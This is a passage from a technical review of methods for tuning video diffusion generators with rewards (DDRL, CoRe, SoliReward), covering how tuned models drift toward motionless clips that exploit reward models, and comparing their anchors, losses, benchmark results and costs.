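Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind SHIFT, argue in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale* that the usual penalty has another weakness. It compares the tuned model with the base model on clips the tuned model generates. As tuning proceeds, these clips can become unlike anything in the base model's training data, which makes the base model's predictions for them unreliable. In one run with a strong penalty, the KL divergence levelled off midway through training, yet later videos still developed unrealistic noise textures.

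Their method, DDRL, uses the KL in the other direction, from the data to the model. This is called the forward KL, and the usual version the reverse KL. The forward KL is large when the model gives real videos a low probability. Up to a constant, minimizing it is the same as minimizing the ordinary pretraining loss on those videos, so the anchor is simple to compute. The complete loss for each generated clip is

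loss = (prediction error on a real clip) − A · log(probability of the generated clip's denoising step)

where A is the clip's advantage within its group, divided by β.

The forward KL penalizes a complete loss of motion much more heavily than the reverse KL does. If 60 percent of real clips move but only 3 percent of the model's clips do, the forward KL is 1.44 and the reverse KL is 0.77. As the model's share of moving clips approaches zero, the forward KL grows without limit, while the reverse KL levels off at 0.92.

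Ye, Zheng and colleagues prove that the ideal result is the data distribution multiplied by exp(r/β). The proof requires them to pass the reward through the function −exp(−x), which their training algorithm leaves out. Without that step the optimum has a different form, which *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) gives as

share = β · (share in the data) / (λ − r)

with λ chosen so that the shares add up to 1. The table applies the three formulas to still clips that score one unit higher, assuming that they make up 40 percent of the base model's output and 10 percent of the real videos.

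| β | Reverse KL to the base model | Data anchor, as proved | Data anchor, without the extra function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 23% | 32% |
| 0.25 | 97% | 86% | 78% |

In this example the data anchor helps mostly because the real videos contain fewer still clips. Tuning still increases their share several times over.

### What people preferred, and what DDRL shows about motion

Ye, Zheng and colleagues used DDRL to tune two sizes of the video generator Cosmos2.5. The reward was either the average of VideoAlign's three scores or the average of five VBench scores. Fifteen people then compared DDRL's clips with those from the base model, DanceGRPO or Flow-GRPO, without knowing which model or method had produced each clip. They cast about 9,600 votes, and DDRL won all 24 comparisons by 3.1 to 22.9 percentage points.

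That is about 400 votes per comparison. If half were ties, a margin below about seven points in any single comparison could be chance, but 24 wins out of 24 are hard to explain by chance. A more serious concern is that about half the voters had worked on the paper and may have recognized the look of their own method's clips.

The votes measured overall preference, and the evidence on motion is thin. The study doesn't report dynamic degree or any other measure of how much the clips moved. Three of the five VBench scores in the second reward (subject consistency, background consistency and motion smoothness) are highest for a frozen clip. For the smaller generator, tuned on VideoAlign and tested on text-to-video, the component scores were:

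| Version | Motion quality | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.45 | 1.69 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.16 | 1.50 |
| Flow-GRPO | −0.43 | 1.67 |
| DDRL | −0.19 | 1.76 |

DDRL's higher motion-quality score doesn't show that it preserved movement, since Choi and colleagues got almost motionless videos after training on VideoAlign alone. The text-alignment score, which rose under DDRL and fell under DanceGRPO, is more encouraging because it should fall when a video leaves out a requested action.

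In one example that directly concerns motion, the prompt asks for a kettle at full boil with many rising bubbles. Ye, Zheng and colleagues describe DanceGRPO's clip as static and over-stylized, although its reward (1.80) is almost equal to that of DDRL's clip (1.83).

They also suggest treating a rise in prediction error on real videos as a warning sign, because the outputs were mostly hacked when this error rose by more than 10 percent during tuning. A developer worried about motion could track the error separately on real clips with a lot of movement, where a generator that has learned to produce little motion should do worse.

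### A frozen reward with a data anchor

In *CORE*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) found that a data anchor was not enough. They tuned the small Wan2.1 model with a latent reward model, which scores the noisy latent directly, so training never has to decode the video. The reward model passes features from an early layer of the generator to a small network, called the reward head, which outputs a score. They trained the head on preference pairs, froze it, and then tuned the generator by reward gradient.

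Without an anchor, the videos blurred by step 15, developed grid patterns by step 24 and collapsed by step 100. With the ordinary flow-matching loss on the training videos as an anchor, the decline was slower:

| Step | Reward | Dynamic degree | Imaging quality | Subject consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68.06 | 67.91 | 96.35 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54.17 | 67.07 | 97.04 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 27.78 | 64.23 | 97.59 |

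If each of VBench's 72 prompts had one clip, the number of moving clips fell from 49 to 20 while the reward rose.

Su and colleagues attribute this to the generator producing clips unlike those the reward model was trained on. After tuning, the features of generated and training videos formed separate clusters. Only 1.3 percent of a clip's nearest neighbours came from the other cluster, and the generated clips received uniformly high scores. The reward head had no labels for clips in that region, so its scores there had never been corrected. Three properties of latent rewards make the generator move away from the training clips faster: small changes to a latent can shift the score, the scorer reads latents without a decoder, and the gradient passes through only one denoising step.

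This explains why the scores stopped reflecting quality, but not why the videos became still rather than, for example, garish. The preference pairs may be part of the reason, because they come from VideoDPO, whose automatic scores can be higher for still videos. The head may therefore have scored calm clips higher even before the generator drifted. Scoring calm and lively clips from the untuned model with the frozen head would test this.

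The size of the loss of motion is also uncertain because the paper's results conflict. Other tables give the frozen-reward run a dynamic degree of 67.06 or 68.1 at step 500 and an imaging quality of about 60, which would mean that the frozen reward damaged the picture but left motion almost unchanged. But Su and colleagues also tested reward models built on four different layers of the generator, and report that dynamic degree fell below 30 with each of them after 290 to 850 updates.

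A frozen latent reward doesn't always suppress motion. *Video Generation Models Are Good Latent Reward Models* (Mi, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which introduced this kind of training for video, also combined a frozen reward with an anchor to real videos. On the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1, VBench's dynamic degree rose from 68.06 to 76.39 at 480p and from 61.11 to 84.72 at 720p. Thirty people also preferred the tuned clips to those from three other tuning methods.

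Mi and colleagues trained their reward model on different labels. Professional annotators judged whether the motion quality of generated portrait videos was acceptable, and the team discarded borderline cases. The generator was also about ten times larger, so comparing the two projects doesn't isolate the effect of the labels. But the comparison does show that freezing the reward model isn't enough on its own to cause a loss of motion.

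### Retraining the reward head

Su and colleagues' remedy, CoRe, keeps updating the reward head on the generator's latest clips. Ye and colleagues had used the same principle in SHIFT when they retrained their discriminators during tuning. Each round of CoRe uses a prompt with two training videos, one preferred and one rejected, and has three steps:

1. The generator starts a clip for the prompt and stops at a chosen noise level. Training adds the same amount of noise to the two videos.
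2. The reward head receives 10 updates, each with a newly generated clip, while the generator stays fixed.
3. The generator receives one update against the refreshed head.

With s for the head's score and softplus(z) = log(1 + eᶻ), the head's loss is

loss = softplus(s(generated) − s(preferred)) + 0.5 · softplus(s(rejected) − s(preferred))

Both terms are Bradley-Terry losses. The first trains the head to score the preferred video above the generated clip. With that term alone, the head could learn to detect a harmless trace of the generator, and tuning would then remove the trace without improving the video. The second term adds a comparison with a low-quality training video, so the head also has to learn what separates good videos from bad ones.

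The generator's loss also has three parts:

loss = max(0, s(preferred) − s(generated)) + λₖ · [1 − exp(−d²/2σ²)] + 1.5 · (flow-matching loss)

The first part disappears once the generated clip scores as high as the preferred video, so the generator gains nothing by scoring higher. In the second part, called the kernel anchor, d is the distance between the two clips' features, and λₖ is 0.03 or 0.05. The third part is the ordinary data anchor.

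Su and colleagues report a dynamic degree of 86.72 for CoRe. Their appendix lists two runs with the complete loss, which scored 81.9 and 84.7, and the table includes the better one:

| Score | Base model | CoRe, main result | CoRe, appendix run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic degree | 68.06 | 86.72 | 84.7 |
| Imaging quality | 67.91 | 64.40 | 61.5 |
| Aesthetic quality | 60.34 | 64.47 | 58.7 |
| Subject consistency | 96.35 | 92.89 | 91.2 |
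| Background consistency | 97.00 | 98.21 | 94.7 |
| Motion smoothness | 98.66 | 97.61 | 97.5 |

Imaging quality, subject consistency and smoothness got worse in the main result, and every score except dynamic degree got worse in the appendix run. The 86.72 figure also doesn't correspond to a whole number of clips out of 72, the number of videos in the paper's own analysis. The appendix figures do correspond to whole numbers, 59 and 61 moving clips, compared with 49 for the base model.

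The VBench total rose from 83.96 to 84.92. Under the leaderboard's weights, the reported gain in dynamic degree would add 1.15 points by itself, so the other scores together lowered the total slightly.

The larger share of moving clips explains little of the drop in subject consistency, although movement naturally lowers that score. Among moving clips, the score fell from 0.95 to 0.90, while still clips stayed at 0.98. If only the mix of moving and still clips had changed, the average would have fallen by less than half a point. Su and colleagues think the moving clips now contain larger movements because the kernel anchor leads the generator to copy the motion of the training video. Subjects that change shape would produce the same drop, and CoRe has no human comparison that could show which explanation is right.

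### Runs in which motion rose and then collapsed

Retraining the reward head did not protect motion by itself. In their first attempts, Su and colleagues updated the head in the same way but left out the kernel anchor and trained the generator towards a fixed score of 0.9:

| Learning rate | Step | Dynamic degree | Subject consistency | Imaging quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 350 | 83.72 | 94.57 | 62.71 |
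| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 400 | 70.83 | 96.32 | 62.79 |
| 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 450 | 16.67 | 97.07 | 57.61 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 300 | 89.67 | 95.59 | 63.75 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 400 | 77.78 | 96.59 | 65.60 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 750 | 19.44 | 97.50 | 62.10 |

A developer who stopped at step 300 or 350 would have reported a large gain in motion. At the higher learning rate, the number of moving clips fell from 51 to 12 over 50 more steps.

The fixed target kept pushing the generator because the generator could not reach it. The head could barely distinguish generated clips from training videos, so its scores for both stayed near 0.55. The relative target did not push the generator on 44 percent of its updates.

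Better labels did not prevent the decline. Su and colleagues restarted the slower run from step 300, using VisionReward to choose pairs for motion, but dynamic degree still fell from 75.0 to 47.2 between steps 325 and 400. Averaging the generator's weights over recent steps slowed the fall, leaving dynamic degree at 58.3.

In the best comparison, three versions start from the same point and differ only in the generator's loss. Dynamic degree ended at 56.94 with the fixed target and at 69.44, close to the base model, with the relative target. Adding the kernel anchor to the relative target raised it to the 81.9 and 84.7 reported in the appendix. This is good evidence that a reachable target and the kernel anchor both help.

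The shared starting point was the generator from step 300 of the slower run, which already had a dynamic degree of 89.67. CoRe therefore seems to have kept most of a temporary gain in motion rather than created a new one. Su and colleagues tested the complete method only at step 600, but the slower run without it reached its lowest dynamic degree, 19.44, at step 750. A longer CoRe run would show whether the motion lasts.

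### Pass-or-fail labels and ties

Training a reward model better before tuning begins might also make it harder to exploit. In *SoliReward*, Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025) had annotators judge one video at a time, marking it pass or fail on deformed subjects, physical plausibility and match to the prompt. Five annotators agreed on 77 percent of these judgments, but on 55 percent when they compared two videos. Part of the gap exists because pass-or-fail answers are more likely to match by chance, but agreement was still higher after correcting for this (0.49 against 0.35).

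They then paired any passing video with any failing one, even from different prompts. Reward models trained on these pairs were about as accurate as those trained on same-prompt pairs, and the method can use prompts with only one video.

This pairing may teach the reward model that calm scenes are better, because a passing video of a lake can be paired with a failing video of a gymnast. At the artifact rates assumed earlier (70 percent for lively clips and 20 percent for calm ones), the calm clip wins 90 percent of the pairs that contain one of each, the same share as when ties are discarded. Pairs from the same prompt would have the same bias if lively and calm versions failed at those rates, but they would at least compare one gymnast with another.

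The loss for a pair also covers ties between two passing videos:

loss = −μ·log σ(Δ) − (1 − μ)·log σ(−Δ)

Here Δ is the difference between the two scores, and μ is 1 when the first video passed and the second failed, or 0.5 when both passed. For a tie, the loss is lowest at Δ = 0. Lian and colleagues wanted to stop the reward model from giving a few passing videos extremely high scores for an irrelevant feature that the generator could then exploit. They left out ties between two failing videos because one may be much worse than the other.

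The ties could also reduce a bias towards stillness. At the same artifact rates, about 40 percent of tied pairs would contain a clean lively clip and a clean calm one, and the loss would push their scores together. At best, this would leave the reward model with no preference between clean clips. A generator whose lively clips fail more often would still get a higher average reward by making calm ones.

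Lian and colleagues tested their reward models by tuning HunyuanVideo with DanceGRPO:

| Reward used in training | Human fidelity, VBench-2.0 | VideoAlign motion quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0.843 | −0.10 |
| VideoAlign motion quality | 0.870 | 0.16 |
| SoliReward, no ties | 0.869 | 0.17 |
| SoliReward, all ties | 0.870 | 0.07 |
| SoliReward, ties between passes only | 0.900 | 0.33 |

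The last three reward models were almost equally accurate on held-out labels (77.6 to 78.3 percent), so accuracy did not predict which would train the best generator. Surprisingly, the generator trained on VideoAlign's motion-quality score ended up scoring lower on it than the best SoliReward run. It may not have been optimized far enough for a fair comparison.

Lian and colleagues report no measure of the amount of movement and no human comparison of the tuned videos, so these results don't show whether tuning preserved motion. About two thirds of the gain in human fidelity came from the identity score, which rose from 0.746 to 0.860, and a person's identity is easier to keep consistent when the person moves less.

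The paper's test for when ties are valid also limits how far the method could extend to motion. Under this test, a tie is valid only if two passes imply identical quality, not just that both cleared a threshold. A label such as "moves enough" fails because it covers both a jog and a sprint. A label such as "the requested jump takes place" comes closer to passing.

### Costs and assumptions about the videos

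A KL penalty needs no data, but the frozen base model has to run alongside the tuned one at every training step. The penalty can also slow learning. *Manifold-Aware Exploration for Reinforcement Learning in Video Generation* (2026) reports that adding it to HunyuanVideo 1.5 training typically improved picture quality but gave worse reward results.

DDRL doesn't need the base model during training. In its lower-compute version, the anchor adds one network evaluation per generated clip to the ten that the reward update already needs. The whole project used about a million GPU hours, mostly because it tuned large generators at high resolution.

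CoRe took only about eight GPU hours, on a much smaller generator, but each generator update requires ten extra clips for the reward head. SoliReward needs no changes to tuning, but its main work came earlier, when annotators labelled 250,000 videos for training and another 50,000 for testing.

The methods also use different references for how much a video should move. A KL penalty uses the base model, including its tendency to produce still clips, while DDRL uses a dataset, here the high-quality videos already used to fine-tune the generator. Developers without such data can use samples from the base model, which worked for Ye, Zheng and colleagues on images. For video, this would bring back the base model's share of still clips.

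CoRe depends most on its data, because its kernel anchor pulls each generated clip towards one particular video for the same prompt. If that video shows the wrong amount of motion, the generator will learn to copy that motion. Su and colleagues call their training videos real, but DPO pairs usually consist of generated clips, so the anchor may keep the model close to another generator's output instead of camera footage. SoliReward has no anchor and relies on the videos its annotators passed being equally good.

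Training on real video does not guarantee that a model will preserve motion. SHIFT's derivation assumes that real video has perfect motion, yet ordinary fine-tuning on real clips halved dynamic degree in the same study. When Mi and colleagues used their anchor without a reward, dynamic degree rose from 22 to 44 on their portrait test but fell from 68.06 to 62.50 on VBench. A developer could use a short run with the anchor alone to check whether the chosen videos preserve motion before adding a reward.
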